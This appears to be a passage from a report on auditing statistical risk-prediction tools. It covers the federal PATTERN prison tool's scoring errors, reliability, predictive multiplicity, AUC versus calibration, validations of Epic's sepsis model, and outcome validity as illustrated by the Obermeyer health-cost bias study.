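Staff had entered only the final level into the computer, not the points for each item, so the research office had to get a sample of paper forms from regional offices to find the causes. Mistakes were most common in complicated items such as incident reports and programs, though some forms were wrong even about whether a prisoner had a conviction for a sex offense. An auditor can find such mistakes much faster if the owner keeps the points for every item.

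Automation eliminated addition errors, but people still create the records the software uses. PATTERN adds points for incident reports. If one officer writes up a prisoner for an argument and another officer doesn't report a similar one, two prisoners who behaved alike get different scores. Rerunning the software can't reveal this, so an auditor would have to give several officers the same descriptions of incidents and see which ones they would report.

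### Scoring the same person again

The usual way to test a questionnaire's reliability is to assess the same people again after a short time. The gap has to be long enough for the assessor to forget the first answers and short enough that the people haven't changed. A points table applied to stored records always passes this test, because the same record always produces the same total.

PATTERN's scores are supposed to change during a sentence. The recency of an incident report adds up to 3 points to a man's score on the general scale. He keeps all 3 for 91 days, then loses one at a time until none are left after a year. His correct score can therefore differ from one day to the next.

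Men who left prison in fiscal year 2017 averaged 41.8 points on the general scale at their first assessment and 35.8 at their last. The last scores predicted new arrests slightly better than the first ones did, which suggests that much of the change was real rather than a sign of unreliability. To isolate the noise, an auditor could find pairs of assessments where none of the 15 items changed and check that the totals match.

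### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers make many choices that they could have made differently, such as which records to train on and, for some methods, which random numbers to start from. Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate overall but give the same person different predictions. Individual-level instability is how much one person's predicted risk changes when the developer builds the same kind of model again. Overall accuracy only loosely limits either. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 could be wrong about the same 30 and agree on everyone, or have no errors in common and disagree on 60 people.

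Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times and applied every version to the same 10,000 test cases. In one experiment they used simulated patients, whose true risk they knew. With 500 training cases, the models had similar average accuracy, between 72% and 74%.

Predictions for individual patients varied widely between versions of the same model. For patients with a true risk of 40 to 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, and 49 points for a neural network with about 34,000 adjustable weights. One version of the network could give a patient a 25% risk and another version 70%. With 5,000 training cases, the ranges shrank to 8 points for logistic regression and 15 for the network.

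Some of the network's instability came from the random numbers used to initialize and train it. Even when it was trained on the same 500 cases every time, its predictions for these patients varied by 14 points, while those of a logistic regression with a non-random fitting method didn't vary. Miller and Blume call the effect of the random numbers comparable to that of new training data, which seems too strong for this example, since new data produced a range of 49 points.

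An unstable prediction doesn't always change the decision. In a second experiment, on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, the network's predictions varied most for patients at high risk. The treatment threshold was about 7%, so a patient whose predicted risk moves between, say, 20% and 40% is above it either way. Miller and Blume therefore also measure a "decision flip rate", which is how often two versions of the model put the same patient on different sides of the threshold.

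The type of model can matter as much as the data. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models from the records of 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein. All five used the same six facts about each patient, and three had an AUC of 0.84. The threshold was low, at 2%, because a missed clot can kill. One of these three models gave one patient a risk of 2.8%, above the threshold, while the other two gave the same patient risks of 1.1% and 1.2%, below it.

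The differences across all patients were even larger. The published error rates imply that one of the three models put everyone above the threshold, another about 74% of patients and the third about 36%. The model that flagged 74% missed 2% of the clots, and the one that flagged 36% missed 18%. A hospital that chose between them by AUC would not see that it was trading missed clots against the number of patients flagged.

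Some of these disagreements have a right answer. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, an older study of 3.8 million English patients, compared versions of a calculator for heart disease. Most women with a risk of 9 to 10% in one version had a risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in another, though the two versions ranked people almost equally well. The scores differed mainly because some versions allowed for the fall in heart disease over the years and others did not. A model that leaves this out is a worse choice, so an auditor who finds that two models give different scores should look for the cause before calling the choice between them arbitrary.

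The evidence from prisons is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of 17,542 releases in Catalonia to look for scoring systems that could replace RisCanvi. They found 78 that predicted return to prison within five years with similar accuracy, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random classified 91% of these people the same way, and all 78 classified nearly 70% the same way. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts.

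Agreement between the models could have been much lower. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r* × (*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is therefore greatest when errors are spread evenly over everyone rather than concentrated on the same people. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on agreement, which is about 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*) for a large number of models with an average error rate *e*. At an error rate of 35%, roughly that of their basic scoring system, the limit is about 54%.

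The 91% may overstate agreement between the models, however. Each of the 78 models also had to have similar error rates for different groups and to lower the score when a prisoner made progress. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions may have ruled out models that would have disagreed more.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in several medical tasks, models with more capacity disagreed less with one another. The extra capacity also made them more accurate, and models that make fewer errors have less room to disagree. Miller and Blume found more disagreement among larger models, but those models were no more accurate than the small ones.

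Researchers also differ on what to do about people whose score depends on the choice of model. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with their basic scoring system, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of returning prisoners that the model missed from 17% to 31%. Adopting the rule is therefore as much a policy choice, like setting a threshold, as a way to remove arbitrariness.

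*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that companies selling high-risk systems in the European Union search for equally accurate models and tell the organizations that use their systems where those models' predictions conflict. An outside auditor can repeat such a search only with the training data, which owners often don't share.

### The January 2021 review of PATTERN

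In the fall of 2020 the consultants Hester and Labrecque received the data and code that PATTERN's developers had used. The National Institute of Justice published their findings in January 2021. Some of the errors were misprints in the official scoring tables, which the Bureau was using:

| Scale | What the tables had | What they should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, men | 0, 2, 4 or 6 points for how recent the last serious incident was | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
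| General, women | 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for the same item | 0, 2, 4 or 6 |
| Violent, women | 0 to 20 points for criminal history | 0 to 10 |
| General, men | Minimum risk for a score below 11 | Below 9 |

The error in criminal history was the most serious for the people it affected. A woman with the longest record got 20 points for it instead of 10, which was enough on its own for medium risk. Altogether, the misprints changed the risk levels of 1,745 people.

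The other errors were in the data the developers had used to calculate the weights. Staff score a prisoner during the sentence, but the developers had measured age and 11 other variables at release. A man assessed at 38 and released at 42 would be in the 41 to 50 age band in the developers' data, but staff would give him the points for ages 30 to 40. The timing made a clear difference for drug treatment, which prisons tend to provide just before release. In the original data 21% of people had completed it, compared with 7% in the corrected data.

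The item for completed programs counted people who had only taken part. The item for work programs counted every day in UNICOR, the federal prison industries, as another completed program. People who had finished both residential and nonresidential drug treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind. Staff were scoring all these items as the manual described, but the weights had been calculated using different definitions.

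The consultants corrected the variables and ran the developers' method again on the same group of former prisoners. The weights changed for 37 of the 60 item-scale pairs (15 items on four scales). They then applied the old and new versions to everyone in custody on November 28, 2020. Of 122,891 men, 10.9% moved to a different risk level, and 5,130 (4.2%) crossed the line between low and medium risk, which affects time credits. So did 348 women (4.5% of the women).

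Totals would not have revealed the problem, because 2,337 of the 5,130 men moved up and 2,793 moved down, changing the number rated medium or high by only 456. The change was small partly because the consultants had set the new thresholds to keep each level about the same size. The wrong weights also did less damage than hand scoring, which had put more than 20% of people at a different level from the one the program calculated.

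The department argued that nobody's ability to earn time credits had suffered, because the pandemic had kept prisoners out of programs anyway. But the National Institute of Justice acknowledged that the scores were one of several factors in deciding who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. A wrong rating could therefore have helped keep someone in prison.

The first version of the review promised a reassessment for all 14,170 people whose risk level differed between the old and new versions of the tool. The department then limited this to the 1,745 people affected by the misprints, because the Attorney General had not approved the new weights. In December 2021 the Bureau was still using the old weights.

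### Why the AUC looked fine

The flawed version of PATTERN had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79 on its four scales, and the corrected version had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79. Someone who looked only at these figures would have seen no reason to make the correction.

One reason is that the AUC depends only on the order of scores. If a man who was later arrested has 70 points and a man who wasn't has 20, an error of a few points doesn't change which ranks higher. Only pairs with similar scores can switch places, and some of those switches raise the AUC. The misprinted cutoff for minimum risk could not have affected the AUC, because the calculation doesn't use thresholds.

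The developers also calculated the AUC from their own files rather than from the scores staff had given. Those files had the correct points, so the misprints did not affect the AUC. The mistakes about dates and programs were in the data used both to build and to test the tool. The AUC therefore accurately measured how well a score based on facts at release predicts arrests, but staff score prisoners earlier, using different facts.

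The consultants found these mistakes by reading the code and comparing each variable with its written definition. If the code counts participants where the manual refers to completed programs, a reader can tell that something is wrong without any arrest records.

Rescoring real cases is a good way to find out how many people an error affects. The consultants and the Bureau's research office calculated everyone's score separately and compared the results, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. When the Bureau automated PATTERN, its staff adjusted two programs in different programming languages until they gave the same results. But two programs that follow the same misprinted table will agree, so someone still has to check the table against the original analysis.

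Software that uses a simple points table can be tested completely with a small number of cases. PATTERN's 15 items have 61 answer categories in all. If the program only adds points, an auditor could check every number on a scale by making up one baseline case and 46 others that each differ from it in a single answer. This method would not fully test a neural network, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others.

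### What one audit can settle

A single audit can settle whether the software computes the approved formula more firmly than it can settle any other question. The answer holds until someone changes the code, the table or the source of the data. Changes of source are easy to overlook. PATTERN used to take a prisoner's education from a form that could be a year old, but version 1.3 takes it from a database with daily information. Such a change can alter people's scores even if the formula stays the same, so an auditor should treat it as a new release.

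An auditor with the training data can also measure how many people an equally accurate model would have scored differently. Training more staff or buying better software doesn't change this result, so the measurement needs repeating only when the developer retrains the model or adopts a new method.

Agreement between assessors needs regular checks even if the model never changes, because it depends on who does the assessments and how they were trained. Retest consistency also needs regular checks wherever a person enters or interprets the facts. One audit can confirm that a fully automated score is always the same for the same record, but the prison still has to check from time to time that its officers record the same behavior in the same way.

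## Predictive validity: whether scores match what happens

After checking reliability, an auditor has to compare the scores with what later happened, testing both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who have the outcome above people who don't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 40 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. A model that does well on one of these tests may still do poorly on the other.

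### Six people and three models

In an invented example, six people leave prison and three are arrested again. One model predicts the risks in the second column. Another predicts half of each of those risks, and a third model gives everyone the base rate of 50%.

| Person | Original model | Halved model | Flat model | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 50% | Yes |
| B | 70% | 35% | 50% | No |
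| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| D | 50% | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| E | 20% | 10% | 50% | No |
| F | 10% | 5% | 50% | No |

Pairing each person who had a new arrest with each person who didn't makes nine pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the person with the arrest. The original model gets two pairs wrong because it ranks B above C and D, so its AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

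The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of arrests by the sum of the predicted risks. The original risks add up to 3.0 and there were three arrests, so the ratio is 1. On average, this model neither overestimates nor underestimates risk.

Halving every risk keeps people in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.78. But the halved risks add up to 1.5, so the ratio is 2, or twice as many arrests as predicted. If the prison treated everyone at 50% or above as higher-risk, the original model would flag four people and the halved model would flag nobody. The flat model has a perfect ratio of 1, but all nine pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the flat model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

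*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing every risk by 100 would not change the AUC, but doctors who followed the model would then withhold advanced surgery even from women who almost certainly had cancer.

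*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on 2 million patients of two British models for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. QRISK2 was well calibrated, whereas NICE Framingham overestimated risk. An auditor who compared only the AUCs would have slightly preferred NICE Framingham, even though it leads to overtreatment.

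### The calibration curve and slope

A model can have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 and still make large errors that cancel out. Suppose it predicts 90% for people whose true risk is 75%, and 10% for an equal number of people whose true risk is 25%. It predicts the right total number of events, but each person's prediction is off by 15 percentage points.

A calibration curve shows these errors. The horizontal axis is the predicted risk, and the vertical axis is the share of people with that prediction who had the outcome. If the model is well calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. In this example, the curve is above the diagonal at 10% and below it at 90%.

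The calibration slope measures this kind of error. The auditor converts each predicted risk to log odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The auditor then uses logistic regression to estimate how fast the observed log odds rise with the predicted ones. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. In the example, the predicted risk of 90% is odds of 9 to 1 and the observed rate of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the slope is 0.5.

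In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model with a slope this low, which predicted deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. Across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, its slope was 0.50 and its observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, so only about two-thirds as many patients died as the model predicted. Its AUC of 0.77, about the same as PATTERN's, did not reveal either problem.

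Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. Researchers tested a model for coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 European and American patients, on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It overestimated their risk and had a calibration slope of 0.63. Re-estimating the weights on the Austrian data improved the calibration. If all the risks are too high or too extreme, the owner can adjust them with a simple formula instead. A formula that keeps everyone in the same order can't improve the AUC, however.

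A model can have a perfect curve without getting each person's risk right. The flat model in the table does, because it predicts 50% for everyone and half of the people had a new arrest. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) reserve the term "strong calibration" for models that predict the right risk for every possible combination of facts, and call this a utopian goal.

### PATTERN and the people released in fiscal year 2019

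PATTERN produces points, not probabilities, so nobody can calculate an observed-to-expected ratio from the score alone. An auditor with the records could use outcomes from an earlier year to convert points into probabilities. If half of the men released in 2018 with 43 points had a new arrest, the prediction for men released in 2019 with 43 points would be 50%. The official revalidation mainly tests how well the points rank people.

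In its August 2024 report, the National Institute of Justice started with 42,717 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. This figure left out people whom another authority was waiting to take into custody and those known to have died within three years. The consultants then excluded 2,424 people, mostly those who had entered prison before September 2006, because the Bureau had first classified them under older rules. That left 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women). The results therefore provide little evidence about prisoners who have served more than 12 years.

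The consultants calculated everyone's scores afterward from Bureau records, as of the first and last assessments in prison. These scores differ slightly from the ones the Bureau uses. The Bureau gives people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes the same credit as people enrolled in them, but the consultants did not. On the general scale, a woman on the waiting list would score 3 points lower under the Bureau's method than in the revalidation.

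| Scale | AUC at first assessment | AUC at last assessment (95% interval) | Minimum risk | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, men | 0.739 | 0.775 (0.771 to 0.780) | 9.6% | 31.4% | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| Violent, men | 0.748 | 0.770 (0.765 to 0.776) | 1.5% | 10.3% | 21.1% | 38.7% |
| General, women | 0.747 | 0.776 (0.763 to 0.789) | 7.4% | 33.7% | 55.8% | 69.7% |
| Violent, women | 0.717 | 0.745 (0.718 to 0.772) | 1.9% | 7.3% | 17.1% | 21.4% |

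*AUCs for events within three years of release, and the share of people at each risk level who had such an event.*

Recidivism rises with each risk level on all four scales, which is good evidence that PATTERN ranks people in roughly the right order. The AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 in the report's summary come from the last assessment before release. The Bureau uses the scores throughout a prison sentence, so the lower AUCs from the first assessment matter too.

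The AUC was almost the same (0.769) among the 20,106 men whose offenses allow them to earn extra time credits, so the overall result doesn't depend on including men whose rating doesn't affect their credits.

Changes in scores during a sentence were also associated with new events. Among men assessed at least twice, 35.5% of those who had moved to a lower level on the general scale had a new event, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed at the same level and 64.8% of those who moved up. Getting older accounted for about a third of the average fall in points.

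Among men who started with the same score, each extra point at the last assessment was associated with about 6% higher odds of recidivism. By that estimate, if a man with 43 points has a 50% risk, a man who started at the same score but is now at 37 has a risk of about 41%. The two men are on opposite sides of the threshold for medium risk, but their risks are much closer together than the averages for the two levels, 58.9% and 31.4%. The estimate can't show whether taking courses reduced anyone's risk.

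### What an AUC of 0.775 means at the threshold

The report's appendix counts people by risk level and outcome. For men on the general scale, the counts add up to this:

| | New event within three years | No new event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 11,473 | 5,393 | 16,866 |
| Minimum or low risk | 4,963 | 13,307 | 18,270 |
| Total | 16,436 | 18,700 | 35,136 |

The rating was wrong for 10,356 of these men, or 29%, so the AUC of 0.775 is not the share who were rated correctly. The rating missed 30% of the men who had a new event, and 27% of the men with a lower rating had a new event.

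If one man with a new event and one without are picked at random, the man with the event has a 77.5% chance of having more points (counting ties as half). The threshold puts both men on the correct sides in only about half of such pairs. It puts both on the wrong sides in 9% and gives them the same rating in the rest. The Bureau loses some of the information in the score by dividing men into two groups, so the AUC falls from 0.775 to 0.70 when it is calculated from the two-way rating instead of the points.

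The share of correct ratings is an even worse summary when the outcome is rare. PATTERN's violent scale rated 89.6% of women correctly. Only 5.5% of the women had a new arrest for violence, so a rule that rated every woman lower-risk would have been right for 94.5%, but it would have missed every woman who was arrested for violence. PATTERN's negative predictive value for women, the share of lower-rated women who had no such arrest, was 95%, only about one point higher than the share among all women.

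### Why 5,157 women can be too few

Only 102 of the women had a new arrest for violence in their first year out. The AUC for that year was 0.760, with a 95% interval from 0.716 to 0.804. With so few arrests, the estimate is imprecise enough that the true AUC for women could be lower or higher than all the three-year results in the table above.

Each of the 102 arrested women determines about 1% of the AUC. They form over 500,000 pairs with the 5,055 others, but every pair includes one of the 102. If five of the arrests had involved women with the lowest scores instead of women with the highest, the AUC would have been almost 0.05 lower.

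When events are much rarer than non-events, the width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes about four times as many events. After three years there were 285 arrests for violence, and the interval had narrowed from 0.088 to 0.054, almost exactly as expected. Dividing the women into risk levels makes the numbers smaller still. The table's 21.4% for high-risk women is 12 out of 56.

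### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar data

An internal validation tests a model on people from the same population as its training data, for example by holding back some of the records. This is a good way to detect overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental features of the training data. But only an external validation can show whether the model overestimates risk in general, because the average prediction will match the event rate in the population that supplied the training data.

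Models usually do worse in external tests. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the developers' data to 0.64 in other data. About a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The rest of the fall suggests the models themselves worked less well.

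PATTERN has held up much better. Its AUCs for 2019 are only slightly lower than those the National Institute of Justice reported for version 1.3 in earlier groups of former prisoners. This is a fairly easy external validation, though, because all the groups came from the same prison system and their data came from the same records.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the software that many US hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

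Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a flagged patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Doctors would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they ignored every alert after a patient's first.

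Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how each side tested the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, because a warning doesn't help a doctor who already knows about the sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. An auditor therefore can't interpret a developer's AUC without knowing what counted as a case and which scores were included.

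Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model covering 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with results from 0.54 to 0.72 at individual sites. Epic's own figures could not have shown outsiders which of its models would do worse in outside tests. Its model for patients whose condition is getting worse had a combined AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests, while its end-of-life model had 0.76, compared with 0.89.

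Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained the new one. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did almost as well when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The outside test broadly confirmed Epic's own range, which this time was 0.83 to 0.86. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the old version.

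Most of the new version's alerts are still false. The researchers set each health system's threshold so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases, and 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because the model isn't reliable that early without one. At Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model gave a useful warning in at most about 42% of the total.

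### How the method of testing changes the AUC

An auditor can get very different AUCs for the same model without making any mistakes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without retraining it. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay and 0.62 when they evaluated the predictions hour by hour.

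The per-stay calculation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore left out any false alarms that patients with sepsis had set off earlier. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

The hourly calculation tests whether the score at each hour predicts sepsis beginning within the next eight hours. By this measure there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when each hospital stay counted once. The researchers also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alerts. This lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones.

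The figure of 0.62 may be too pessimistic for hospitals that have retrained the model. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. But they pooled predictions from all hours, whereas Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. When a model's alerts interrupt nurses all day, the figures per prediction are closer to what the staff experience.

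The AUC also depends on which patients count as having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a retrained version of the new model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to doctors. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

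With the definition most common in research, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The model can easily rank these people below patients with sepsis, so including them raises the AUC. An auditor should insist on a separate figure for the people for whom the decision is difficult.

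The scores at Mass General Brigham run from 0 to 100, but they also weren't probabilities. When read as percentages, they were off by an average of 5 points. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so predicting 2.9% for every patient would have produced a smaller calibration error without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

### Why "AUC above 0.7" is a bad pass mark

Researchers often declare a model valid if its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Van Calster and colleagues objected in a 2023 paper that such criteria "lack scientific underpinning". The National Institute of Justice uses a similar rule for PATTERN, calling an AUC of at least 0.714 "strong" and one of at least 0.639 "moderate".

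The figure of 0.714 comes from a convention in psychology that calls a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups large. If the scores of people with and without the outcome follow two equally wide bell curves whose averages are that far apart, the AUC is 0.714. The convention is a reasonable way to describe a difference between groups, but it has nothing to do with prisons and doesn't show whether the score is accurate enough to decide who gets time credits.

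Whether a model is useful depends on how bad each type of error is. Doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. A prison system might not accept nine people wrongly rated higher-risk for each correct rating. The AUC doesn't account for how bad each error is, so Van Calster and colleagues conclude in a 2024 paper that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

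A pass mark for AUC also gives people a reason to choose a convenient test. At Mass General Brigham, the same model would pass a mark of 0.8 if the test included everyone and fail if it included only patients admitted from the emergency department. A high AUC isn't enough to approve a model, but a very low one can be a good reason to reject it, since no threshold will make a model useful if it ranks people hardly better than chance.

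Some researchers think the AUC is misleading for rare outcomes and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows the positive predictive value at each possible true positive rate. They are right that a model with an AUC of 0.92 can still produce mostly false alerts. The 2024 paper argues that the AUC measures ranking correctly even in such cases, and that the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate and ignores people whom the model correctly rated low. It is simpler to report the AUC with the positive predictive value at the threshold in use, as most of the sepsis studies did.

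### Reporting and appraisal standards

An auditor often has to start from someone else's validation study, and studies of prediction models often leave out key details. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist of what such a study should report, whether the model is a simple formula or a neural network. It replaced a 2015 version that focused on regression. Studies of prediction models are numerous, with at least 731 on Covid-19 appearing in the first year of the pandemic.

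An auditor can use the checklist to see whether a study gives enough information to judge it. Among other things, the people in the test data should not also be in the training data, and they should resemble the people the model will be used on. Under the guidance, evaluation covers calibration and usefulness as well as discrimination. Including calibration matters because studies report it much less often than discrimination, as Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019.

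A study can report everything and still be badly designed. PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging whether a study's design could have biased its results. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was tested, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. The questions cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Answering "no" or "probably no" to a question about testing signals a high risk of bias in that area.

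Another review, *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, lists more of what the tool covers, including sample size, missing data and leakage, which is when information from the test data or the future gets into a model. The tool also covers whether the predictors would be available when someone uses the model. The original PATTERN data failed this check because they described people at release, but an appraiser could have noticed the problem only if the developers' report had given the correct dates.

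Van Calster and colleagues (2024) consider four things essential to report for a medical model: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome, and a measure of whether decisions would improve. In its guidance, the Justice Department's own Bureau of Justice Assistance also recommends checking calibration and warns against relying on a single measure. PATTERN's revalidation includes recidivism rates for each risk level and AUCs with intervals, but its accuracy tests don't include a calibration plot.

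Neither checklist can show that the published numbers are correct. Anyone can recalculate PATTERN's predictive values and error rates from the counts in the appendix, but recalculating the AUCs would require the individual records, which are unpublished.

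## Whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters

Discrimination and calibration measure how well scores agree with a recorded outcome, such as an arrest. They do not measure the outcome's construct validity, which is how well it represents what the decision is about. If arrests were a poor measure of crime, PATTERN could predict arrests perfectly and still be a poor guide to who will commit crimes.

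### Stand-ins for crime, harm and illness

In an invented example, people leave prison for two neighborhoods, and in each one 40 of every 100 commit a new offense. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second, so the records show 20 arrests per 100 people in the first and 10 in the second. A model that predicts arrests well will rate people in the first neighborhood as twice the risk, even though both groups offend equally often. An auditor who compared its predictions with the arrest records would find the model well calibrated.

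Arrest records can also include people who did nothing wrong. In *First Step Act*, an early analysis of recidivism under the law, Bhati (2023) explains that the Bureau of Prisons counts an arrest whether or not a charge or conviction follows.

A child protection agency has a similar problem. It wants to know which children are in danger at home, but much of the harm is never noticed. Removals from home are easy to find in the records, so a developer may choose removal as the target outcome. But removal reflects a decision by officials rather than the harm itself, so the records miss children whose suffering nobody reported and include some who would have been safe at home. If investigators see the score before they decide, a high score can also make the predicted removal more likely. An auditor could compare the scores with hospital records of injuries, which the agency doesn't control, although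 these would miss most neglect.

Health spending turned out to be a misleading measure of how sick patients are, in a way that ordinary accuracy tests could not detect. It looks like a safer choice because sick people need care and care costs money, so we would expect the patients who cost the most to be the sickest.

### The 2019 study of a health-risk algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

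The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

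The model passed a calibration test for cost, the outcome it was built to predict. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

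The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients could be sicker than white patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as trouble getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination.

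To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These two figures come from a swap that relied on how sick the patients actually were in the year the model was predicting, which no model could know in advance. They therefore don't show the effect of giving the model a new target, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes them that way. The researchers who made the swap tested a change of target separately, by training three new models on two-thirds of the data and applying them to the rest.

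| What the new model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

*Patients with the highest predicted risk under three targets, from Obermeyer and colleagues.*

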